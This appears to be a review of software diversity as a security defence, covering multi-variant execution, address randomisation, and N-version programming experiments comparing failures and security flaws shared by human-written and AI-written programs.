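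The developers also tried a second way of making the variants differ, in which every instruction carries its variant's tag. The system checks and removes the tags before the instructions run. Because both variants receive the same input, any code an attacker injects will have the wrong tag in at least one of them.

When the two variants used different addresses, Apache's response time rose by 18 percent under a light load. At full load, its throughput fell by 48 percent because the processor did all the computing twice. With tagged instructions, full-load throughput fell by 63 percent. Yeoh and Wang (2024) reduced the overhead by duplicating only a program's sensitive functions. On server programs, their system used 20 percent fewer processor cycles and 49 percent less memory than the best existing multi-variant systems, with a similar slowdown.

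Programs that do several things at once remain difficult to handle because two uncompromised variants may do them in a different order, which looks like an attack. Detecting an attack also doesn't keep the service running. In the prototype, an attacker who could no longer take over the server could still force it to restart.

### When extra variation helps the attacker

*Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity*, from the software research company Galois, describes a more elaborate multi-variant system built under a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Galois led a team that wanted to protect old C and C++ programs without finding and fixing each memory flaw. The team's compiler could shuffle functions, variables and heap objects, and scramble stored data with a different key in each variant.

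Adding a variant or transformation does not always improve the odds of stopping an attack. If an attack had a 10 percent chance of getting past each of three variants, multiplying would give a 0.1 percent chance of getting past all three, but Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* explains why this calculation can be badly wrong. In one of its examples, applied here to the login program, two variants both store the return address 72 bytes from the start of the buffer, but the function the attacker wants is at a different address in each. Both variants receive the same long user name, so the same value overwrites both return addresses. That value can be right for only one variant, so the other crashes and the monitor raises the alarm.

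Adding random padding can remove the protection that the shuffled functions provided. If the return address stays at 72 bytes in one variant but moves to 104 in the other, an attacker who knows both layouts can put the first variant's value at position 72 of the user name and the second's at position 104. This single input takes over both variants, which continue to behave alike.

The same padding would have been useful on two machines running independently, because an old exploit would have missed its target on one of them. In a multi-variant system, what the variants share matters as much as how they differ. Galois recommends "twin" variants, which have the same data layout but different code layouts and scrambling keys. A third variant with its data in reverse order can catch overflows that run in only one direction.

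Padding can also make attacks harder to detect. An overflow that changes a permission setting in one variant might damage something important in another and reveal the attack. With more padding, the overflow is more likely to hit unused space in that other variant and go unnoticed.

Scrambled data can also give less protection than its key length suggests. With a 64-bit key, an attacker who overwrites a value in one variant has almost no chance of producing the same chosen value in another. But a program may only check whether the administrator flag is nonzero. Almost any garbage value is, so every variant is likely to treat the attacker as an administrator. Galois addresses this by comparing the exact values across variants whenever a program bases a decision on them.

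*Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes several combinations of diversity techniques that an attacker can break even though none of the techniques is vulnerable on its own, so testing each one separately would have missed the weakness.

### What moving targets cost and why few people use them

Evans and colleagues examined five classes of attack and found that continual changes substantially hindered only attacks that discover a secret in stages, such as blind return-oriented programming.

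Changing the layout helps even less when attackers make guessing easier, as in heap spraying. A malicious web page fills much of the browser's memory with copies of the attacker's code, so a jump to almost any address lands on one. Evans and colleagues report that a well-made attack of this kind often works at the first attempt. A new random layout makes little difference because the attack works under most layouts.

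Some attackers learn the layout from one request and use it in the next. Changing the layout between the two requests would stop them, but software can build the exploit automatically, so the gap is only about two network round trips. Evans and colleagues suggest also changing the layout after crashes or suspicious messages. A skilled attacker might then look for a way to probe without causing a crash or sending a suspicious message.

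How much frequent changes slow a program depends on what changes. Helix, which replaces its instruction-scrambling key every 100 milliseconds, slowed a standard set of test programs by 14 percent on average. Nearly all of that slowdown came from the layer of software that translates instructions as they run, so changing the key added very little. But scrambling instructions protects only against injected code, not against the attacks of Shacham, Snow and their colleagues, which use code already in the program.

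Moving the program's own code slows it down more. Snow and colleagues cite an experimental operating system that took nearly 50 percent longer to do the same work when it re-randomized itself every second, and over 10 percent longer when it did so every five seconds. If a browser could re-randomize every five seconds, the 2.3-second attack, started at a random moment, would still finish before the next change 54 percent of the time. Later measurements on other programs suggest that the layout would have to change at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program, to outpace this kind of attack.

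After more than a decade of research, ASLR was still one of the few moving-target defenses in wide use. A defense that changes a system often breaks something users or administrators depend on, and the added security may not be worth the trouble. Shacham and colleagues noted that randomized programs are harder to debug and support. Many of the stronger techniques also need the source code, which the people running a program often don't have.

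ASLR succeeded partly because the loader, which puts a program into memory, can apply its simplest form without changing the program. Stronger forms spread more slowly. When Evans and colleagues wrote in 2011, Ubuntu Linux randomized the location of a program's own code only for selected programs, because it slowed programs on 32-bit machines and there were doubts about compatibility. The MySQL experiment showed that attackers benefited from such exceptions.

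### From shuffled layouts to rewritten source code

An AI-written variant of the login program would compile to different machine code, with its functions at different addresses. *Galápagos* reports that its tool produces variants that differ in this way and in their internal behavior while running, although the tool proves that they do the same job. An exploit with fixed addresses should therefore fail on a rewritten program, just as it would on nginx compiled for another release of Debian. But if the overflow survives the rewrite, an attack that reads the layout from the running program should work about as well as before, whether a compiler or a language model produced that layout. Against memory-corruption exploits, then, a rewrite that keeps the flaw offers little more protection than a recompiled copy, which costs about a cent.

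Rewriting might leave different versions of a program with fewer flaws in common, but these experiments can't predict that gain. Shacham, Bittau, Snow and their colleagues wanted to know what randomization achieves once a flaw exists, so they all attacked programs that contained one. They had no reason to count how many independently written servers would have had the same overflow, or how many new flaws rewriting would have introduced.

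The experiments are also a poor guide to how hard it is for attackers to adapt when the flaw is in a program's logic. Attackers could automate the search for a memory layout because they were always looking for an address, and whether the program crashed showed if a guess was wrong. Suppose a rewritten password reset accepts an expired code where the old one accepted a blank. No tool from 2013 would have found the new flaw by following pointers. Someone has to work out what the new code does, and the effort depends on how quickly a person or an AI system can do that.

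Running rewritten variants side by side would be harder than running shuffled ones. Two separately written programs make different system calls in a different order, so the kernel monitor would constantly detect disagreements. The HACQIT project, which predates the N-variant prototype, ran Microsoft's web server alongside Apache and compared only the status codes in their replies. This avoids many false alarms but misses attacks that change a file or a page's contents without changing the status code.

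Comparing separately written programs, as in N-version programming, can expose logic errors that randomizing a program's layout cannot. The developers of the 2006 prototype suggested combining the approaches by running two Apache variants with different addresses alongside Microsoft's server. The Apache pair would reliably catch attacks that use absolute addresses, and the third server would have some chance of catching the rest.

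In 2011, Evans and colleagues set aside variants with different high-level behavior because people usually had to write them by hand and a moving target needs a great many. AI removes much of that labor. They also objected that such variants differ in ad hoc ways, which makes it hard to reason about the protection they give, and AI doesn't resolve that. Replacing the source code is also unlikely to be fast enough to stop an attack that takes two seconds. A defender can counter such attacks by changing the memory layout after every crash, and use rewriting for the slower job of removing flaws from some of the variants.

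## Experiments: do AI-written versions fail on the same inputs?

A rewritten program is safer than the original only if it avoids some of the original's mistakes without adding as many of its own. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how often separately written programs share mistakes. They give many programmers the same specification and count the inputs on which several of the programs fail. In 2026, three groups ran this kind of experiment on AI-written programs.

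### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

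Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input by chance. They calculated the probability that no program fails and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from one. Over a million inputs, that comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

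Programs written a continent apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Given their individual failure rates, the two would have failed together by chance less than once in a million tests.

About half of the 45 mistakes that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Counting coincident failures can therefore understate how many programs share a mistake.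 An attacker who understands the mistake can look for an input that triggers it in each program.

Several of the shared mistakes also appeared in the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, which weakens the objection that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They concluded that N-version programming is less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Campos and colleagues point to a later experiment that had better-trained programmers, a stable specification and a cleaner process, and produced far fewer coincident failures.

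### The same test with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each for a Pascal, a Python and a Rust version. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the others never produced a usable program file.

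On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The versions averaged 387 failures each, compared with about 700 for the students' versions in 1986. This comparison may overstate the AI systems' advantage over human programmers, because later experiments with people also had much lower error rates, according to Shape of Code.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. That excess is smaller than in 1986, but it is understated because one version failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with that version account for about 85 of the expected 115. The excess is far larger within each language. Ron and colleagues observed 419 coincident failures in each, whereas independent failures would have produced about 3 among the Pascal versions, 5 among the Rust versions and 24 among the Python versions. Since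 only 429 inputs caused coincident failures across all the languages, the three sets of 419 must be almost identical.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems, although none of the 11 Codex versions failed on any input.

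Ron and colleagues attribute the shared failures largely to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification doesn't say which of two angles to measure and rounding makes the choice matter. It fits the circle mistake less well, because it is clear enough what it means for points to fit inside a circle. A clearer specification might not stop a model from using the wrong formula.

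The models may share such habits because they learned from much of the same code. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) recalls the explanation that people taught the same way overlook the same things, and suggests that language models may have a similar weakness.

### How much a majority vote helps

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They concluded that N-version programming with coding agents is useful despite the shared mistakes.

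The number of failure-free groups overstates the benefit of voting, because 27 versions never failed on their own. If two of them are in a group, they outvote the third member whenever it is wrong. Exactly 7,371 groups contain two of these versions and 2,925 contain three, so 10,296 groups could not have failed, however much the mistakes in the other 21 versions overlapped.

Voting could make a difference only in the remaining 7,000 groups, where at least two of the three members had mistakes. It removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22 percent. The other 5,452 groups still failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. When voting didn't remove every failure, it usually left nearly all the failures caused by the circle mistake.

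These counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 versions shared the circle mistake, since 5,406 groups of three would then contain at least two of them. That would be a flaw overlap of 38 percent. In a randomly chosen group of three, most versions would have the mistake 31 percent of the time, so voting would reduce the chance of it only slightly.

The average fell from 387 failures to 131 mostly because the other versions outvoted the one that failed 10,469 times. That version accounts for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for single versions would be 173.

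Comparing versions can be more useful than voting on their answers. A version with the circle mistake has about a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. But over a million inputs, it would disagree with a correct version about 419 times, and a developer could find and fix the mistake by investigating one of those disagreements. At least one version has to be right, but no trusted reference program is needed.

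### Twelve models on 224 problems

The repetition of the 1986 experiment used one specification, and one mistake dominated its results. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest-style programming problems, excluding those that were very easy or very hard for AI. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. The group discarded the 41 percent that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests per problem and 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

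On average, a single program had an 88 percent chance of passing every test for its problem. A majority vote of five programs raised this to 91 percent. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 95 percent, so voting achieved only 44 percent of the possible gain. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was 24 percent with five programs and 27 percent with three.

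Mixing prompt styles hardly helped, even though one of the three styles asked the model for an unconventional solution. Groups that mixed styles captured 0.44 of the possible gain, compared with 0.42 for groups that used only one. Mixing models helped much more, especially when the models were both strong and different. The pair that captured the most, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 in groups of five.

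Even so, no combination of models beat the best model alone. Groups that mixed GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini solved 97 percent of their problems completely, while GPT-OSS by itself solved 98 percent. A defender who wants one reliable program should therefore start with the best available model. A vendor who wants different flaws at different sites still has a reason to mix models, but the sites that get the weaker model's version will probably have more flaws.

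Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. The number of failures that two programs shared was about 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that increase comes from having twice as many edge-case tests, which makes any overlap stand out more, but the overlap itself also seems to be larger. This matters for security because attackers choose their inputs and can pick edge cases.

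Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. One problem required a program to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of checking where the values were. As with the cosine mistake in 1986, programs that failed on different inputs often shared a flaw.

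The study did not include the largest models available. Its stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which suggests that diversity between models might grow as they improve. But each strong model still tended to repeat its own mistakes, so asking the same model for another version would not prevent shared failures.

### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Campos, a co-author of that study, also worked with Almeida, Gashi and Stankovic on the paper that applied the theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller to AI-written programs. The researchers chose three contest problems for which they had thousands of human solutions written before AI models were in common use. They had 14 models write 24,800 programs for each problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

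They looked at pairs of programs and counted a failure only when both programs failed on the same input. Their main measure is the improvement ratio, the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. If a single program fails on one input in 10,000 and a pair fails on one in a million, the ratio is 100. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail on only one input in 100 million, and the ratio would be 10,000. In general, independence gives a ratio of 1 divided by the failure rate of a single program.

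To compare programs of similar quality, the group removed the worst ones until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. The table shows the results for two of the problems.

| Pair | 3n+1 problem, single programs fail 1 in 10,000 times | Factovisors problem, single programs fail 1 in 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one AI program | 6,342 | 407 |
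| Ratio if failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program worked best in both cases. For some sets of programs on the 3n+1 problem, the mixed pairs even failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this negative covariance.

On the 3n+1 problem, programs from some AI models rarely failed on many inputs where human programs often did. A program receives two whole numbers and must run a calculation on every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43 percent of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed only about 2.5 percent of the time. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests. The likely mistake is a loop that counts upward from the first number to the second, so it never runs when the first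 is larger. The commercial models nearly always avoided this mistake, though their training data may have included online discussions of the problem. Programs from smaller models that anyone can download had trouble with the same tests as the human programs.

On the third problem, AI-written programs failed often on almost every test, while human-written ones did much better. Campos and colleagues suspect that the models got details such as the output format wrong. Human and AI programmers can therefore have very different weaknesses, and which does better depends on the problem.

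High improvement ratios can be misleading because most of the programs left in these comparisons are perfect. Suppose 99 percent of programs never fail and the other 1 percent all contain the same mistake, which makes them fail on 1 percent of inputs. A single program then fails on one input in 10,000 on average. A pair fails only if both programs are faulty, so it fails on one input in a million on average, and the ratio is 100. The ratio is high even though all the faulty programs fail on the same inputs, because a faulty program usually has a perfect partner. The failure-free groups of three were misleading for a similar reason.

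Campos and colleagues also warn that a single mistake can inflate the ratio when few faulty programs are left. In one comparison, pairing human programs with those from the downloadable models gave a ratio of more than 2.9 million, whereas independence would give 100,000. They call this figure deceptive because the human program provided almost all of the pair's reliability.

Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, made the failures of AI-written programs less similar on two of the three problems. It also produced more programs that didn't work at all. On the Factovisors problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

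### Does changing the programming language help?

The three studies disagree about the value of writing versions in different languages. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, where each version had failed at least once. In 81 of the pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit. Groups of programs in different languages captured 0.44 of the possible gain, compared with 0.37 for groups in a single language.

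Campos and colleagues found a much larger effect on the 3n+1 problem. At a failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java gave an improvement ratio of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for pairs of AI programs chosen regardless of language. They think asking for another language leads a model to build the program's logic differently.

The kind of mistake explains part of the disagreement. The circumcircle formula is wrong in both Pascal and Rust, so translating it doesn't help. In contest problems, programs also fail because a number is too large for its data type or because they run out of memory or time, and languages differ in how they handle all of these. *Shape of Code* doubts that language matters much, arguing that mistakes and assumptions tend to be the same in every language.

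The studies also measured the effect differently. Campos and colleagues reported extreme ratios for a few problems after removing the worst programs, so those ratios depend heavily on whether the few remaining faulty programs in C++ and Java share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues averaged over 224 problems and kept every program that passed the basic tests, so their estimate is probably a better guide to what a defender would gain on an unfamiliar task.

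Two versions in different languages can also share code without anyone noticing. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes 34 chess engines that coding agents wrote in 17 languages. A few called an existing chess library instead of containing their own code to compute moves. If two versions of a login program rely on the same password library, a flaw in that library affects both.

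The choice of programming language could still matter more for security than these tests suggest, because some languages prevent buffer overflows automatically and none of the three studies measured that benefit.

### Proving that versions are equivalent

A model that writes a new version from a specification can introduce new mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had earlier helped to develop *Galápagos*, which prevents this by requiring a proof that each new version behaves like an existing reference function. *Galápagos* also guards against compiler bugs, such as a real one that made a compiled program print −1 instead of −3.

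A language model first writes several alternative versions of a C function, in either C or Go. The tool discards any that don't compile or that fail the project's tests. It then translates the original and each remaining variant into a common intermediate form, and a checking program tries to prove that the variant gives the same output as the original for every possible input. If the checker finds a difference or can't complete the proof, the tool rejects the variant. The final program runs all the accepted variants together and stops if any of their outputs differ.

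The developers tried this on 30 functions from widely used cryptography and multimedia libraries. Of 600 variants, 455 passed the tests but only 170 passed the proof. Some of the others may have been correct, because the checker couldn't handle every instruction. But the proof also caught mistakes that the tests missed. One variant of a cryptographic function passed every test but returned about 7 billion instead of about 13 trillion for one pair of inputs.

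*Galápagos* detected all three compiler bugs its developers tested. In each case, the original function gave a wrong answer, the variants gave the right one, and the program stopped. Running two versions took about twice as long as running one. Compiler optimization also removed much of the variety, leaving only 93 of the 170 proven variants with distinct machine code.

However, the proof shows only that a variant matches the reference function, not that the reference function is right. Suppose a developer gives the tool a function with the circumcircle mistake. For the three points in the earlier example and a radius of 6, the reference function reports that they don't fit. A variant that uses the correct formula reports that they do, so the checker rejects it. Every variant that passes the proof gives the same wrong answer, so the flaw overlap is 100 percent and the program continues without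 raising an alarm.

Proving each version equivalent to the original therefore prevents new logic errors but preserves the old ones. A proof against a separate formal specification could rule out both, but only if the specification contained the right rule.

### Random inputs and real attacks

All the programs in these experiments were small. The students' programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and the functions in the *Galápagos* tests had at most 34 lines. Knight and Leveson noted that many mistakes in large systems occur where components connect, so their results apply only to small parts of such a system. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to overlap even more in real software because its requirements are less clear than those of contest problems. But a large program also allows more design choices, and a mistake in one design may have no equivalent in another.

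The experiments also measured how often programs give wrong answers, not whether anyone can attack them. Random tests are poor at finding rare mistakes. If one input in a billion triggers a mistake, a program with that mistake has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a million random tests. All 27 of the AI versions that never failed in testing could share such a mistake, and an attacker who reads the code might find it without guessing any inputs.

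Attackers also send inputs that the specification doesn't allow. Nogueira and colleagues used an AI agent to check that their test inputs obeyed each problem's stated limits, which makes sense for measuring reliability. But if the specification for the login program limited user names to 63 characters, tests chosen this way would never include the 200-character name that lets an attacker take over the server.

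## Studies of security flaws that AI models repeat

Two login programs can differ in language, structure and every line of code and still be open to the same attack. Studies of security flaws give some idea of how often this happens, but they don't all measure the same kind of shared flaw.

If one version of the login program accepts a blank reset code and another accepts a forged login cookie, both flaws belong to the same class, since each lets a stranger in without a password. An attacker who knows the class knows what to look for, but still needs a different exploit for each version. If both versions accept a blank reset code, but one expects it in a web form and the other in a different message format, the attacker only has to repackage the exploit, which takes little work. If the format is the same too, one exploit works on both versions unchanged. Most research on AI-written code measures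 shared classes, which are the easiest of these similarities to count and the least useful to an attacker.

### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who knows which AI model wrote a website can predict its flaws without seeing its code. Their method relies on a Feature–Security Table, which lists the flaws that tend to accompany each visible feature in one model's work. The attacker builds the table in advance:

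1. The attacker has the model write a set of web applications.
2. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, search the code for insecure patterns. Each pattern has its own rule, such as one for database commands that include unchecked text from a visitor.
3. A program links each finding to one of 59 things a visitor can do, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. It relies mostly on strong clues in the surrounding code, such as a function named "login" or a page address ending in "/signin".
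4. For each feature, the table ranks the rules that turn up unusually often with it, ignoring any combination seen fewer than three times.

The ranking uses this score:

score = log(P(rule given feature) ÷ P(rule)) − log(1 + 0.8 × number of times the table already uses the rule)

If a rule accounts for 30 percent of findings near login code but 10 percent of findings overall, the ratio is 3. If that rule already appears in the table for one other feature, the second term divides the ratio by 1.8. This division keeps a few very common findings from filling the table.

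The attacker then visits a new website built by the same model, notes what visitors can do there, and looks up each feature. This produces a short list, averaging about five CodeQL rules and eight Semgrep rules.

Kordonsky and colleagues used six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,050 programs. Of these, 900 were websites of five types: e-commerce, internal tools, social media, blogging and dashboards. For each type, every model built five applications five times, each time from a different wording of the request, and these 25 programs went into that model's table. Each model also built five other applications of each type for testing. The remaining 150 programs came from a benchmark of smaller applications.

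The prediction counted as a hit if at least one rule on the list matched a scanner finding in the target. A hit therefore does not show that an attack would work. In a sample the group checked by hand, 82 percent of CodeQL's findings and 74 percent of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns, and the rest were false alarms.

The tables had a hit on 69 percent of the test websites with CodeQL and 73 percent with Semgrep, compared with about 10 and 20 percent for the same number of rules picked at random. Results varied with the type of application. With CodeQL, every e-commerce site was a hit for all six models, but the rate for internal tools was between 25 and 60 percent. Each of those figures comes from at most five websites.

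The group also reports that tables still work when they contain no applications of the target's type, and concludes that models repeat the same patterns across types of application. The figures are odd, because one would expect an easy type to stay fairly easy. Without the target's type in the table, Claude's hit rate falls from 100 to 73 percent on e-commerce but rises from 50 to 90 percent on internal tools. All five of Claude's CodeQL figures are consistent with pooling the ordinary results for the other four types. If they were calculated that way, they don't measure transfer between types.

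A more informative control used the wrong model's table, for instance predicting Grok's flaws from Gemini's table. The share of a website's Semgrep findings that the table predicted fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points, to about three-quarters of the share predicted with the right table. Most of what the tables capture is therefore common to all six models, although Kordonsky and colleagues take the drop as proof that each model has its own fingerprint.

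Many of the repeated flaws are also missing protections. Claude's table lists a missing limit on the number of requests per visitor for 15 of the 22 features. Without a limit, an attacker can guess passwords rapidly, but that is much less serious than accepting a blank code that opens any account.

The results for reworded requests are the most useful to a defender who wants several versions from one model. Across five versions of an application, only 12 percent (Grok) to 36 percent (Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor) of the combinations of feature and flaw appeared in more than one version, so most appeared in only one. This is better for diversity than the hit rates suggest, because nearly every website can count as a hit even if each has a different flaw from the table's list.

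In one worked example, the table shortened the search for flaws, but somebody still had to write each exploit. For a matchmaking website that Grok had written, the table pointed to unsafe handling of text in the search and login features. Kordonsky and colleagues confirmed that the search feature passed visitors' text unchecked into a pattern-matching function, where a 30-character input could tie up the program for almost seven seconds. They also found that the site didn't limit login attempts. They couldn't confirm a third attack, meant to bypass the login, because the database wasn't running.

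Building a table is cheap. The predictions stopped improving after about 20 applications, and model usage for the main set of 900 applications cost $419.

### Different models, similar flaws

If AI models share most of their weaknesses, buying versions of a program from several AI companies offers less protection than it seems to. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each to write the same three office scripts: one to collect product prices from web pages, one to send templated emails and one to sort new files into folders. Of the 17 classes of flaw in the nine scripts, nine appeared in scripts from all three models and 14 in scripts from at least two.

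Some of the programs shared quite specific flaws. Every price collector would fetch any address it received, including pages on a company's internal network. Every file sorter used the destination folder named in its settings file without checking it, so anyone who could edit that file could make the script write elsewhere on the computer.

The overlap is probably overstated, however. Kahn and Hastings had one AI tool, Claude Code, review each script and list at most five problems. It listed five every time, 45 in total. If the tool always looks for the same flaws first, it will report similar ones in every script, and the limit excludes any further flaws. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and each model wrote each script only once.

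*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which eight models completed 1,071 Python tasks, and lists each model's ten most common types of weakness. The eight lists together contain only 11 of the 21 types that the tasks targeted. Eight random selections of ten would almost certainly have covered nearly all 21. But the benchmark has up to 70 tasks for some types and far fewer for others, which pushes the same types to the top of every list. The models were also from GPT-4o's generation or earlier.

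Two models can be prone to the same flaws and still seldom have them in the same place. In the same test, the flaw that a task was designed to invite appeared in only 4 percent of StarCoder2's programs and 15 percent of GPT-4o's.

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) make an even coarser comparison in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*. They ran a scanner over five models' answers to 4,442 Java tasks and found that security flaws made up about 2 percent of the problems in every model's code. Similar proportions do little to show whether the models produce the same flaws. All three researchers work for Sonar, which sells the scanner.

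Two tests of coding agents address more directly whether models put the same flaw in the same place, and their results differ. The security company Tenzai gave five agents a task that included a feature that could easily let outsiders send requests through the server. SecurityWeek reports that all five introduced this flaw, although none of their applications contained an exploitable database injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The company DryRun had Claude, Codex and Gemini build the same applications in stages. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, adding player logins and saved games to a game was the riskiest stage for all three, but only Claude introduced a way to switch off the second login step. Different agents seem more likely to introduce flaws in the same features than to make exactly the same mistake, at least where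 the logic is complicated.

### Is it the model or the task?

A person writing the price collector in a hurry might also forget to block internal addresses. Kahn and Hastings attribute the flaws they found to the task, and if they are right, switching to a different model or a human programmer would do little to prevent them.

Kordonsky, Kahn, Yan and their colleagues tested only AI-written code, so their results don't show whether models share more security flaws than human programmers do. Settling this would require giving programmers the same requests and running the same scanners on their code. The nearest evidence concerns reliability, where Campos and colleagues note that separate human teams tend to find the same test cases difficult. That makes shared security flaws likely among people too, but it doesn't show how people compare with models.

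The tools that come with a task also affect how secure the code is. Amplifying scored the security of code that Claude and Codex wrote over 12 sessions. Both scored between 92 and 96 percent with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and between 73 and 75 percent with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of that gap came from protections built into FastAPI. The agents did differ in places. Claude signed login tokens with a standard library, while Codex wrote its own signing code in at least two of six sessions and left out some protections.

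Many of the shared flaws are missing protections that nobody asked for. A speaker at AppSec Day Israel (2026) reported that coding agents left out login limits and several other standard protections in every test, in most cases without attempting them. If every version lacks a protection because the specification never mentions it, adding it to the specification will reduce the overlap in flaws more cheaply than ordering another version.

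Models can often identify the likely weakness themselves. Yan and colleagues asked each model, before it wrote any code, to list five weaknesses the task might invite. GPT-4o's list included the right one in 765 of the 1,071 tasks, and in those tasks the rate of the targeted flaw fell from 14 percent to 0.4 percent. So the model could identify the danger when prompted but did not always avoid it otherwise. But on a different benchmark, the same step raised GPT-3.5's rate from 12 to 22 percent, mostly in tasks where its list missed the right weakness.

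The task and its tools probably explain more of the overlap in flaws than the tendencies of any one model do. The strongest evidence is the wrong-table control, since all six models built the same applications and most of the predictions carried over from one model to another. Mixing models can still help a defender somewhat, but the defender should write down the security requirements first.

### Would a second model catch the mistake?

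A defender could also use a second model to review the first one's code. This helps only if the second model finds flaws that the first one missed, and research on other tasks gives reasons to doubt that it will.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9 percent of such questions. More accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures on contest programs. Both findings can be true if better models fail together less often but are more likely to make the same mistake when they do.

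In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

Reviewing may be harder still, because the reviewer sees the writer's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system is more likely to adopt another's wrong answer if it was already likely to give that answer itself. By that logic, a reviewer that would have failed to handle blank reset codes in its own code is especially likely to approve code with the same flaw.

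At least one of the 15 models knew the right answer to 98 percent of the legal questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right. In code review, the defender can test a suspected flaw. If one of 15 reviewers suspects that a blank code opens an account, the defender can try it on a test copy. One reviewer that notices the flaw is therefore enough, even if all the others approve the code, but the defender also has to test every false alarm.

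The nine office scripts offer a little direct evidence. Claude Code reported security flaws in every script by the other three models, so a reviewer from another company can at least raise many objections. But Kahn and Hastings had no independent list of the flaws in those scripts, so they couldn't tell what Claude Code had missed. Measuring shared blind spots would require programs with known flaws and a count of how many each reviewer finds in its own code and in other models' code.

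### Random choices that are easy to guess

Diversity schemes depend on making different choices for different machines, and AI models are poor at choosing randomly. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Raising the temperature to its maximum didn't noticeably help.

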